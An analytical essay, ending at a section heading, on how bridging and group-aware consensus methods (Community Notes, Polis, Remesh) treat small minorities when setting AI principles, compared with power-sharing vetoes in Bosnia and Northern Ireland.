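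The current system doesn't sort raters into groups. It places each rater and each note on a line, using past ratings, so that raters who judge notes alike are close together. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the model behind the score, which predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{u,n} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term $\mu$ is a general baseline and $i_u$ is the rater's tendency to be generous. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that comes from whether the rater and the note are on the same side or on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X generally requires it to reach 0.40.

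Suppose, for simplicity, that $\mu + i_u$ is 0.5 for everyone. Nine raters at +1 on the line call a note helpful, and one rater at −1 does not. The model can fit all ten ratings with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$, so the note fails even though 90% of its raters found it helpful. If the tenth rater had also called it helpful, $i_n$ would be 0.5 and the note would pass. The real system requires more evidence and penalises extreme estimates, but it treats one-sided support similarly.

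When a note fails, as most do, the post stays up without a correction, so the default favours whoever posted it. Andreou and Sirivianos give a worldwide publication rate of 10.85%, using data from June 2026. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 90% of X’s Community Notes unpublished, study says*, found that the rate fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025 for notes in English, but rose from 3.6% to 7.1% for notes in Spanish. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found a rate of 6% for notes in German.

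Notes on divisive subjects do even worse. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, when X also let AI programs write notes for people to rate.

| Subject | Human-written notes shown | AI-written notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 11.2% | 22.2% |
| War and conflict | 7.1% | 13.2% |
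| Politics | 5.7% | 15.8% |

These figures don't show how many notes failed because of the rule, since many never get enough ratings. R Street Institute separated the two causes for the AI-written notes. About 22,500 of the 31,464 had no verdict, and only 7,040 of these lacked ratings. This implies a filter for one-sided support held back about 15,500, or roughly half of all the AI-written notes. But one-sided support does not always mean the other side objected, because sometimes only one side has rated the note.

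Andreou and Sirivianos largely avoided this problem by studying notes with at least 100 ratings. They found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that hardly divided raters by politics, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on this second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. They point out that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful on their merits, so disagreement may not account for the whole gap.

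A case from Los Angeles shows more clearly how accurate notes can fail. After the mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. He had received 21,870 votes, but a news feed showed his figures a minute after the other candidates'. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes corrected it, and most of those had plenty of ratings, but X showed none of the 51. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can become "a veto on a basic factcheck".

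The media watchdog NewsGuard later checked 189 posts containing false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found that 176 had no visible note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). This is weaker evidence about the rule, because the 176 posts may include some that nobody had written a note for, as well as those whose notes failed.

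Defenders of the rule can point out that it stops one political side from getting a note published without any support from the other, which the old majority rule allowed. Bertani and colleagues found that raters and notes divided less sharply into two camps after the change. Independent evaluators also gave the later notes higher scores on average, although the difference could be due to chance. X made other changes at the time and the number of contributors grew, so the researchers do not claim that the new rule caused the improvement. They describe a trade-off in which X labels fewer notes, but those it labels have broader agreement.

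The success of AI-written notes on politics suggests that careful, neutral wording can win over more raters, as supporters of bridging hope. But the AI programs may also have chosen easier posts, and X still did not show 84% of their political notes. ISD, a research institute that studies online extremism and disinformation, adds that people might trust the programme less if it covered more controversial posts.

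On X, volunteers choose what to rate, and *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small, unusually polarised minority supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. A developer holding a vote on AI principles could instead recruit a representative sample and ask everyone to vote on the same statements. That would deal with the shortage of ratings and reduce the influence of the most active partisans, but it would not have helped the corrections in Los Angeles, where the problem was disagreement among the raters.

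## The objection that small minorities are never detected

Group B may struggle to get its own principles adopted, but it can at least block other people's. A minority inside B may not be able to do even that. Suppose that 30 of B's 400 members all oppose a principle, and that about 95% of everyone else supports it: 570 of the 600 people in A and 352 of the other 370 in B. B's agreement rate is then 352/400, or 0.88, and the group-aware consensus is

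$$0.95 \times 0.88 = 0.836.$$

The principle easily passes the mark of 0.72. The 30 would need another 49 objectors in B to stop it.

Now suppose that the algorithm puts the 30 in a group of their own and nobody changes their vote. None of the 30 agreed, so with pseudocounts their agreement rate is

$$\frac{0+1}{30+2} = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.03.$$

The other two groups still agree at about 95% each, so the product falls to about 0.03 and the principle fails. Six objectors among the 30 would be enough to block it. The change in grouping alone has taken the 30 from no power to a full veto.

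### How a minority disappears

Several steps in the Polis procedure make it unlikely to separate the 30. First, Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on the statement. Here 922 people agree and 78 disagree, so the average is +0.84. That guess is off by only 0.16 for a supporter who never saw the principle, but by 1.84 for one of the 30 who never saw it. Polis then places that person on the map as someone who almost agrees.

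Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, suggests that this method may be too crude. Grossi also objects on democratic grounds to filling in votes at all, because it attributes views to people who never expressed them. This objection also applies to Remesh's more sophisticated predictions.

Missing votes also hide what the members of a minority have in common. Suppose ten statements distinguish the 30 from other participants, and each participant votes on a random seventh of all statements, about the proportion in Huang and colleagues' experiment. For any two of the 30, the chance that they both voted on the same statement among those ten is less than one in five.

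**Two dimensions.** Principal component analysis then keeps the two lines along which participants differ most. If a share $q$ of participants disagrees with a statement and everyone else agrees, the variance of the votes is $4q(1-q)$. If $m$ statements divide people in exactly the same way, the spread along that line is

$$4q(1-q)\,m.$$

The table compares three disagreements, assuming that everyone votes on everything and that the disagreements are roughly independent of each other.

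| Disagreement | Share on the smaller side | Statements | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 20 | 19.2 |
| Another large dispute | 30% | 10 | 8.4 |
| The 30 against everyone else | 3% | 10 | 1.2 |

The map shows only the first two disputes. To replace the second, the 30 would have to differ from everyone else on about 73 statements instead of ten. Polis's correction for people with few votes doesn't help, because it stretches positions on the finished map and can't restore a dispute the map left out.

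Grossi notes that principal component analysis is not a technique for yes-or-no data such as votes, and questions whether its goal suits democratic deliberation. The method minimises the total squared distance between participants' full voting records and their places on the map. A large error for 30 of 1,000 participants can add less to that total than small errors for the other 970.

**Clustering.** K-means has a similar bias. It looks for groups that minimise the total squared distance between participants and the centre of their group. Separating $n_1$ people from $n_2$ others, whose centre is a distance $d$ away, reduces this total by

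$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2.$$

Separating the 30 from the other 370 in B therefore reduces the sum of squared distances by $27.75\,d^2$. But the algorithm could use the third group to cut A in half instead, which reduces the sum by $37.5\,w^2$ if A's 600 members lie evenly along a line of length $w$. Separating the 30 gives the larger reduction only if $d$ is more than about $1.16\,w$, so they must be further from the rest of B than the two ends of A are from each other. A group of five would have to be nearly $2.8\,w$ away.

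**Number of groups.** Polis also has to decide whether to have a third group at all, using the silhouette coefficient. For each participant, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of their own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The participant's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and Polis prefers the number of groups with the highest average score. Suppose that people within A, within the 30 and within the rest of B are on average 2 units apart, that the 30 are 4 units from the rest of B, and that both are 10 units from A. With two groups the average score is about 0.79. With three it drops to 0.68, mainly because the 370 people left in B now have another group only 4 units away. Polis would report two groups, even though the 30 are twice as far from the rest of B as the people there are from each other.

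Polis also reports at most five groups. Two large disputes that cut across each other can divide the public into four camps, which leaves one group for all the smaller minorities.

### Evidence from 119 conversations

In practice Polis seldom gets near that limit. For *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) searched the web for public Polis conversations and collected data from 271, excluding duplicates and demonstrations. The main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters, a clear voting period and no obvious data problems. These contain almost 6.9 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, while the largest, for the German political movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants. They are not a random sample, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

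Gelauff compared the number of groups Polis reported with the number it would have produced by clustering the final votes from scratch with the same settings.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Recalculated (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

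The number changed in 42 of the 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in 9. The difference arises because Polis updates the groups while people are still voting, and each update starts from the result of the previous one. Two conversations with identical final votes could therefore end up with different groups if the votes arrived in different orders. Randomness in the software does not explain the difference, because the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases when Gelauff repeated the calculation from different random starting points.

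Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are more accurate. But the order in which votes arrived could determine whether a borderline minority had a veto.

This is hard to check afterwards. Polis exports the final state but none of the earlier ones, and Gelauff, who also found several bugs in the code, could not meaningfully recover the reported groups. If a developer used those groups to choose principles, a losing minority could not learn from the published data why it had no group of its own. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. That makes sense for a report on public opinion, but if the groups have vetoes, organisers who choose a clustering method after seeing the votes can also choose who gets a veto, so they would need to commit to a method beforehand.

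These figures give the number of groups but not their sizes, so they don't show how often a minority of 3% gets its own group. Two groups may also be correct if the public has two camps, and one of them may be small. The recalculation reached the maximum of five groups in 12 conversations, and some of those might have had six if Polis allowed it, although Gelauff considers the minimum of two the only limit that ever has an effect.

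Polis places participants in a group only if they have cast at least seven votes or voted on every statement, so some participants never enter one. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six or fewer votes in their first session, and only about 8.5% are known to have come back for another. If members of a minority leave early because the first few statements have nothing to do with them, the map will show fewer of them than took part.

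### Statements that few people see

A minority can only stand out if people vote on the statements that set it apart. How often Polis shows a statement depends on its priority. Suppose that a statement has $n$ votes, of which $n_a$ are agreements and $n_p$ are passes. Small and colleagues published the priority formula, and Gelauff found an equivalent one in the source code:

$$\left[\frac{n_a+1}{n+2}\left(1-\frac{n_p+1}{n+2}\right)(1+E)\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-n/5}\right)\right]^2.$$

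The first factor favours statements that people agree with, and the second reduces the priority of statements they pass on. The last factor gives new statements a large bonus that fades as votes come in. $E$ is the statement's distance from the centre of the two-dimensional map, so Polis gives extra exposure to statements that separate people along the map's two axes. A statement that separates a minority in some other direction gets little of this extra exposure.

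The formula gives higher priority to statements that voters agree with. If two statements have the same $E$ and ten votes each, one that everybody supported has 121 times the priority of one that everybody opposed. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. It is still 225 if the first statement has 29 agreements and the second has one.

Early passes lower a statement's priority even more than early disagreements do. A statement whose first five voters all pass has 1/1,296 of the priority it would have if all five agreed, compared with 1/36 if all five disagree. A proposal that an AI should format its answers for screen readers may lose most of its audience because the first few people who saw it had no opinion.

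This affects a minority's own proposals more than its objections. The principle that the 30 oppose has wide support, so Polis would show it often, and most of the 30 could vote against it. But if they proposed an alternative that most people rejected, fewer participants would see it, and the 30 would have fewer chances to show that they vote alike.

The order matters more when the list is longer. In 48 of the conversations, the list was short enough for people to vote on nearly all of it, and the median participant completed 93%. In another 64, the list was much longer and the median participant completed only 15%. Polis also didn't always use the priority formula. It gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

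Moderators can remove a minority's statements, and Polis then ignores the votes on them when it draws the map. Across all the conversations that Gelauff sorted by length of list, moderators rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted. Among statements that had already received at least ten votes from other people, the rejected ones had a pass rate 6.7 percentage points higher than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. Many of the rejected statements may have been unclear or off topic, but a statement that matters only to a small minority could also draw many passes, and a moderator might mistake it for an irrelevant one.

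### Fairer maps and clusters

Grossi thinks computer scientists should redesign both the map and the clustering with fairness as an explicit goal. The new map would lose as little information as possible while guaranteeing that participants are represented fairly. The new clustering would give a similar guarantee for the groups, since ordinary k-means can leave people in a cluster whose centre is far from their views. Grossi presents both as open problems and does not settle what "fairly" should mean.

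The definition of fairness matters a great deal to the 30. One existing standard, proportional fairness, protects any set of participants who make up at least $1/K$ of the public, where $K$ is the number of groups. A clustering is unfair to such a set if some other centre would be closer to every member than that member's present centre is. With 1,000 participants and five groups, a set needs at least 200 members to be protected, so the 30 are too few on their own. Other methods that researchers call fair require each cluster to contain a balanced share of every protected group. These methods would spread the 30 across all the clusters, but they need to be together in one cluster to have a veto.

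The HDBSCAN algorithm might detect small minorities better. It looks for places on a map where people lie close together, and Red Dwarf, the Polis Community's reimplementation of Polis's calculations, now supports it. HDBSCAN does not need to know the number of groups in advance, and the organisers can set a minimum group size. With a minimum of 20, the 30 could qualify if they were close enough together and far enough from everyone else. Red Dwarf also offers alternatives to principal component analysis, and these might preserve smaller differences.

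However, HDBSCAN leaves isolated people without a group. If a developer calculated group-aware consensus from its results, those people's votes would not count, whereas k-means includes them in a larger group's agreement rate. The Computational Democracy Project is trying out newer algorithms for later analysis but is cautious about adding them to Polis's live system.

Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, tried a simpler way of forming groups. They objected that k-means often produces groups of uneven size or leaves out people with unusual views. They worked with vTaiwan and with Kultur Komitee, a citizens' committee that awards arts funding in the Swiss city of Winterthur, but used the new method only in Winterthur.

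Their method, radial clustering, starts with the same kind of two-dimensional map as Polis. It measures each person's direction from the centre as an angle, then divides the map into wedges. The wedges start out equally wide, and the algorithm moves their boundaries until each contains about the same number of people. In Winterthur it produced six groups of six or seven people.

The groups discussed which projects to fund and had no veto. Participants first met with people who had voted like them, then in mixed groups. The mixed groups' choices closely followed the earlier individual votes, while the like-minded groups' choices departed more from those votes. Seven projects won funding mainly because of the like-minded groups, compared with three for the mixed groups. Among survey respondents, 76% said the decisions in the like-minded round reflected their preferences, and 55% said so of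 the mixed round. These results suggest that less popular ideas do better when their supporters can meet separately, although only 35 people took part and everyone did the two rounds in the same order.

But equal slices would not necessarily give a small minority a veto. Cutting the public of 1,000 into six would put about 167 people in each slice. Even if all 30 opponents were in the same slice, its agreement rate would be about 0.78, so the principle would pass under the minimum rule. Radial clustering also relies on a two-dimensional map, which Yang and Bachmann acknowledge may lose important information. People who differ from the rest on a dimension the map leaves out could end up in any slice.

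### Scattered and absent minorities

A better algorithm could in principle find 30 people who vote alike on many statements. It would be much less useful for finding a minority whose members agree on only a few statements, such as the 50 blind participants divided between A and B.

Suppose A and B give opposite votes on 50 statements, while the blind participants differ from everyone else on five. If agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, each opposite vote adds 4 to the squared distance between two people. The squared distance from a blind member of A is 20 to a sighted member of A and 200 to a blind member of B. Any algorithm that groups people by overall similarity will therefore leave the blind participants split between A and B, even if everyone votes on every statement and the algorithm uses all the votes instead of a two-dimensional map.

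Polis also doesn't account for the fact that those five statements matter more to blind voters than the other 50 do. It groups people only by their pattern of votes, regardless of what the statements mean (Connor, 2026, *Computing consensus*). A blind person's vote on whether answers should come as pictures therefore gets no extra weight.

Some minorities are missing from the vote. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 0.1% of the population. A sample of American adults, like the one Huang and colleagues used, leaves out children and people in other countries by design, even though the resulting model could affect them. No clustering method can give these people a veto, because they cast no votes.

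### Whether a small group should have a veto

Supporters of Polis can fairly reply that "never" is too strong. In December 2024, a vTaiwan conversation on regulating AI had 104 voters, and Yang and Bachmann report that Polis divided them into five groups, so at least one group had 20 members or fewer. But a group of 20 would be nearly a fifth of the voters, so this is weak evidence that Polis would find a minority of 3%.

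Polis can display a group of five beside one of thousands, but only after its algorithm has identified those five people as a group. Taiwan's organisers used a rule with the same limitation. In a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, a speaker explains that when there were two groups, a statement needed as many supporters as there were people in the larger group plus half the smaller one. That meant 80% of the public for a 60% to 40% split and 90% for an 80% to 20% split. With A and B as the two groups, the principle that the 30 oppose needs 800 supporters and passes with 922, but it would need 985 and fail if the groups were the 30 and everyone else.

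There are also good reasons not to make detection too easy. Nearly every statement has some opponents, and if an algorithm could turn each statement's opponents into a group, almost nothing would pass. Small groups are also easier to fake. Polis usually recognises participants by a browser cookie, and Gelauff notes that someone who clears it can count as several people. If groups of 30 had a veto, a few determined people could try to manufacture such a group in any conversation open to the public.

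A small group can still be distinguished from noise if its members oppose several of the same statements. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 5% chance of opposing any given statement, independently of everything else. About 50 people will oppose a particular statement by chance, so 30 opponents of a single statement mean very little. But only two or three people would be expected to oppose a particular pair of statements, and the expected number for a particular set of three is 0.125. If 30 people oppose the same three statements, coincidence is a very poor explanation.

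An organiser can only run this test if the same people have voted on all three statements. If everyone votes on a random seventh of the list, there is about a 92% chance that none of the 30 will have voted on all three. A developer who wants to give a veto to real minorities, but not to groups that are only noise, should therefore ask everyone to vote on a common set of statements. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session, which leaves room for a useful common set if it includes the subjects on which minorities are likely to differ.

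## The proposal to name the protected groups in advance

If an algorithm is likely to miss a minority, the organisers can name that group themselves. Before the vote, they decide which groups must agree. They then ask participants which of these groups they belong to and calculate each group's agreement rate. If the 50 blind participants were a named group, their agreement rate on the statement about answers in pictures would be zero, and the statement would fail however they voted on everything else.

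Naming the groups also helps with minorities that a random sample would barely include. An organiser who has put blind people on the list can recruit 100 of them, and because the minimum rule ignores group size, the extra recruits don't give the group more weight. Publishing the list beforehand also stops organisers from choosing the groups to suit themselves once they have seen the votes.

### Remesh and the policies of 2023

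Organisers using Remesh usually name the groups in advance. Blair and colleagues give the example of peacebuilding, where organisers might specify Israelis and Palestinians. The parties to a conflict are fairly obvious, but choosing groups for the general public takes more judgement. For their guidelines on AI assistants, Konya and colleagues used 19 segments based on six characteristics: five age bands, two genders, three categories each of religion, race and education, and three political affiliations. One person could belong to six segments.

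Each of the three policies took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans. In the first round, 250 to 300 people learned about the subject, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. The software selected the answers with the highest minimum agreement across segments, and the language model GPT-4 turned them into 30 to 40 possible clauses. Each clause's score was the minimum agreement for the answer behind it multiplied by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that answer supported the clause. One clause, for example, scored 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The facilitators then chose 7 to 15 clauses, experts revised them, a second round of participants suggested changes, and a third round of 1,000 people voted on the result.

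| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest of the 19 segments | 70% (women, Black, non-religious, and high school or less) | 75% (non-Christian religious) | 72% (Republicans) |
| Lowest of the three political segments | 72% (independents) | 77% (Republicans) | 72% (Republicans) |

Support was high throughout, but the outcome could still depend on which groups were listed. If a policy had needed 72% support in every listed group, all three would have passed with only the political segments listed, but the medical policy would have failed with all 19 segments listed. Women, who made up half the sample, were among the segments least favourable to the medical policy, so the group that decides the outcome under the minimum rule isn't always a minority.

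The largest gap in support was between two groups that were not among the 19 demographic segments on the list. Of the participants who were more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported the medical policy, compared with 54% of those who were more concerned than excited. If the second group had counted as a segment, the lowest support in any segment would have been 54% instead of 70%. This group made up 26% of the sample but 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that true support for the policy could be as much as 10% lower than they measured.

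### The limits of a list

Konya and colleagues drew the segments so that each had at least 100 people in the final vote, which meant merging small minorities. Jews, Muslims and Hindus each made up 1 or 2% of the sample, so they shared the "non-Christian religious" segment with everyone else of a minority faith. Suppose such a segment has 100 members, ten of them Muslim. If all ten oppose a clause and 80 of the other 90 support it, the segment's agreement rate is 80% and the clause passes a threshold of 72%. Its Muslim members then have the same problem as the undetected 30 in group B.

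The race segments were White, Black and Other, so Hispanic participants had no segment of their own either. Hispanic people make up 19% of the population but were only 7% of the sample. Groups may be coarser still in the early rounds, when fewer people take part. A results screen from the first round on vaccines divides 273 participants by religion into two groups, 152 religious and 121 not religious.

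Even a sample of 100 people gives an imprecise estimate of a group's support. Suppose 78% of each of ten separate groups support a statement, and 100 people are sampled from each group. Each sample has about a 6% chance of showing less than 72% support by chance. The probability that at least one of the ten does is nearly half, and one is enough to block the statement under the minimum rule. A longer list of groups therefore produces more accidental vetoes unless the organisers recruit more people from each group.

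Using six characteristics at once partly answers Blair and colleagues' criticism that bridging platforms rely on a single division of the public. But it does not protect people whose position comes from a combination of characteristics. If a sample of 1,000 has 400 non-religious people and 270 Republicans, and only the 30 non-religious Republicans oppose a statement, agreement is still 92.5% among the non-religious and 89% among Republicans.

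When members of a protected group disagree with each other, the group's veto can serve the smaller side. A statement might ask an AI to describe liberal as well as conservative readings of religious texts. In a religious minority with 100 participants, 71 might want this and 29 might not. With a pass mark of 0.72, the 29 can block the statement for everyone, including the 71 members of their own faith who want it.

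A veto also gives people a reason to lie about who they are. If 20 sighted people joined the group of 50 blind participants, their objections would be just enough to keep agreement among the 70 members below 72%. They could then block any statement without any blind person's support. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting people who stated their characteristics before anyone knew what the vote was about.

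### Lijphart's mutual veto

Governments have named groups and given them vetoes for much longer than AI developers have. The best-known theory of these arrangements is Arend Lijphart's consociational democracy, which he developed in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He recommended that deeply divided societies govern through a coalition of all the main groups, share out seats and public money in proportion to size, let each group run its own affairs where possible, and give each a veto over decisions that affect its vital interests. He considered this mutual veto equivalent to Calhoun's concurrent majority.

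Lijphart took seriously the danger that a minority would use its veto to dominate everyone else, but thought it was limited. A group that blocks too much invites the others to do the same, and it suffers from the resulting deadlock too. He also expected groups to use the veto less if simply having it made them feel secure. These restraints depend on leaders who meet repeatedly and remember what happened last time, so they would not work in a one-off survey about AI.

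In a 1995 essay, Lijphart distinguished predetermined groups from self-determined ones. A constitution with predetermined groups names them, as Cyprus's 1960 constitution named Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The island's Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one of the two communities. With self-determined groups, people decide for themselves which groups matter, for example by voting for parties under proportional representation. Lijphart generally preferred self-determination because nobody has to decide which minorities deserve recognition or assign individuals to them, and because the system adjusts when people's loyalties change.

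Remesh's segments are predetermined. Polis's clusters seem closer to self-determination because they come from participants' own votes, but participants don't choose their cluster and usually can't know in advance which one they will be in. A self-determined version would let participants form their own groups and ask for a veto.

### Bosnia and Herzegovina

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, part of the Dayton Agreement that ended the 1992–95 war, names three "constituent peoples", the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs, and classes everyone else as "Others". The House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament, has five delegates from each people. If three of a people's five delegates declare that a proposal would destroy one of that people's vital interests, the proposal needs a separate majority among each people's delegates. This is the minimum rule with a pass mark just above one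 half.

The "Others" include members of smaller ethnic minorities and people who identify with no single group, for example because their parents came from different groups. They cannot sit in the House of Peoples or on the three-member Presidency, so they have no veto and no say in when one is used. Before the war, one of the seven seats on the presidency was reserved for someone from the category of "others".

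Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, both held prominent public positions but could not stand for either body. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) that their exclusion was discriminatory. Some members of the named peoples are also excluded. A Serb who lives in the half of the country called the Federation cannot stand for the Presidency, and neither can a Bosniac or Croat who lives in the other half, Republika Srpska.

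Slaven Kovačević later challenged the system as a voter, complaining that its ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the candidates he preferred. He won in 2023, but in June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber declared his case inadmissible. It found that he had abused the right to apply, partly by concealing information about his Croat affiliation. According to the court's *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), it also found that he was trying to change the electoral system rather than defend a right of his own. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, suggests that the judges wanted to avoid another clash with a national constitution.

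Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025) warned that this decision could in effect overrule the earlier judgments. It has not done so for people who want to hold office. In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), upheld a complaint from Zlatan Begić, a member of parliament who could not become Chair or Deputy Chair of the lower house because he belongs to the "Others". The judges saw no reason to depart from *Sejdić and Finci*. In *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026) they reached the same conclusion about the Federation's President and Vice-Presidents. But N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026) reports that on the same day the court rejected Begić's argument that the House of Peoples should not have the same power as the lower house. Excluded candidates can therefore still win in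 Strasbourg, but a direct challenge to the power-sharing system is likely to fail.

Winning the case has changed little in practice. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe still called for constitutional reform to carry out the 2009 judgment in *The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), although it welcomed a new working group on the subject. OKO.press' *Bośnia* reported that some citizens still could not be elected when Bosnians voted on 4 October 2026.

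The mediators at Dayton had hoped the ethnic rules would be more temporary. They accepted them reluctantly because some of the warring parties insisted, and added a clause giving European human rights law priority so that the country could phase the rules out. But amending the constitution takes a decision of parliament, including the House of Peoples, so the people who benefit from the list have to agree to change it.

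The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, pointed out in 2005 that a veto can do damage without anyone using it. Politicians don't bring up a proposal if they expect one people's delegates to block it, and a delegation that refuses to compromise is in a strong position. The commission did not think it realistic to abolish the veto, and recommended defining vital interests narrowly, focused on subjects such as language, education and culture. More recently, news.at's *Nationalisten führen bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina* described a continuing political crisis in which the dominant ethnic parties have repeatedly blocked central government decisions.

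### Northern Ireland

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 created an assembly for Northern Ireland whose members must designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Most votes need only a simple majority, but some need cross-community support. This requires either a majority of all votes, of unionist votes and of nationalist votes, or 60% of all votes and at least 40% in each bloc. Neither test sets a separate threshold for the "others".

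The assembly elected in 2022, for example, had 90 members, of whom 37 were unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If everyone votes, 23 unionists or 22 nationalists can defeat a measure that needs cross-community support. The 18 others cannot defeat one even if they all vote against it, because the remaining 72 members are 80% of the assembly. In 2001 three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, temporarily redesignated themselves as unionists so that their votes would count towards the unionist majority the First Minister needed for re-election.

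The petition of concern extends this rule to ordinary business. Any 30 members can sign one to require a cross-community vote on a measure. Members used it more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016, although many of those petitions dealt with different amendments to the same bills. The Democratic Unionist Party had 38 of the 108 seats at the time, so it could submit one alone.

It did so in November 2015, when the assembly voted by 53 to 52 in favour of same-sex marriage. Most unionists voted against, so the motion failed. The petition was meant to protect unionists and nationalists from each other, but same-sex couples belong to both communities and have no designation of their own. A named group used its veto to block something this scattered minority needed. The law changed only after the UK Parliament legislated in 2019, while the assembly was not sitting.

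A 2022 law made the petition harder to use. The 30 signatures must now come from at least two parties, so one large party can no longer act alone, and the signatories have to confirm the petition after a 14-day wait. The votes of members designated as "other" still carry less weight once a petition succeeds.

### "Exclusion amid inclusion"

The political scientists Timofey Agarin, Allison McCulloch and Cera Murtagh call this problem "exclusion amid inclusion". Power-sharing brings the main groups into government by making membership in those groups the way into power. This leaves out everyone else, including small ethnic minorities, people who reject the official categories, and people who care more about something else, such as gender or sexuality. On this view, the exclusion results from how the system includes the main groups, so better administration alone would not remove it.

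Reserving places for the people left out may not be enough either. *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes discrimination against them in practice, even in regional institutions that set seats aside for them. It suggests either letting the smallest minorities elect their own representatives directly or abolishing ethnic quotas and simplifying the federal system.

Supporters of the vetoes reply that the vetoes helped end wars. Bosnia's government told the Strasbourg court in 2009 that the time was "still not ripe" for simple majority rule, and used the same words in the Begić case more than 16 years later. Bosnia's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument in 2006, ruling that preserving the peace justified the restrictions for the time being. The Venice Commission found it understandable that groups with so little trust in each other would need special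 safeguards after a war.

This defence is strong, because armed groups might not sign an agreement that lets their enemies outvote them. It is less clear how much the vetoes contributed to the later peace. The Venice Commission thought that Bosnia's system had more or less worked only because of the High Representative, an international official with extensive powers. The argument also weakens with time. The need for the three peoples' consent in 1995 does not explain why a Roma or Jewish citizen still could not stand for the Presidency in 2026.

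### What a developer can learn from power-sharing

The peace argument, which is the strongest reason for restricting vetoes to a few powerful groups, hardly applies to a list of principles for an AI. Rejecting a principle doesn't bring down a government, and a developer surveying the American public doesn't need the consent of armed parties. An exception might be a model meant for use by both sides of a conflict, where Remesh's experience in peacebuilding would be more relevant.

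A developer can also avoid some of the exclusion fairly easily. A survey can count the same person as Black, female, religious and a Democrat, whereas Bosnian politicians who want a seat reserved for one of the constituent peoples must declare a single affiliation. The developer can also give people outside the main categories their own agreement rate, as Konya and colleagues did with their "Other" segment for race. This leaves them better off than the "others" in Belfast or Sarajevo, although people who share a leftover category may have little in common.

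The Venice Commission's advice on vital interests suggests limiting each group's veto to statements that affect that group. Blind participants, for example, could veto statements about how an AI presents information, but not statements about politics or religion. This would limit accidental vetoes and give people less reason to pretend to be blind. But somebody would have to decide which statements affect which groups, and a statement can harm a minority in ways that nobody notices until the model is in use.

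The preventive effect is probably weaker in a public vote, since participants can propose statements without asking a party leader and gain nothing by being stubborn. But organisers could bring it back by leaving out subjects on which they expect a group to object. Konya and colleagues gave their facilitators this kind of discretion in selecting 7 to 15 clauses from a longer list. They acknowledge that such decisions have significant effects, and that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the process's legitimacy.

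The hardest problem is deciding who can change the list. In Bosnia, the named groups can protect their position because reform needs their votes. Participants in an AI survey have no such control, so a developer could add a missing minority before the next vote, but could just as easily remove one whose objections had become inconvenient. As one safeguard, an outside body could approve the list before each vote, and any minority could apply for a place on the list by showing that a principle could affect its members differently from other people. The people deciding on these applications should not all come from groups already on the list.

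## The proposal to make blocking power proportional to size

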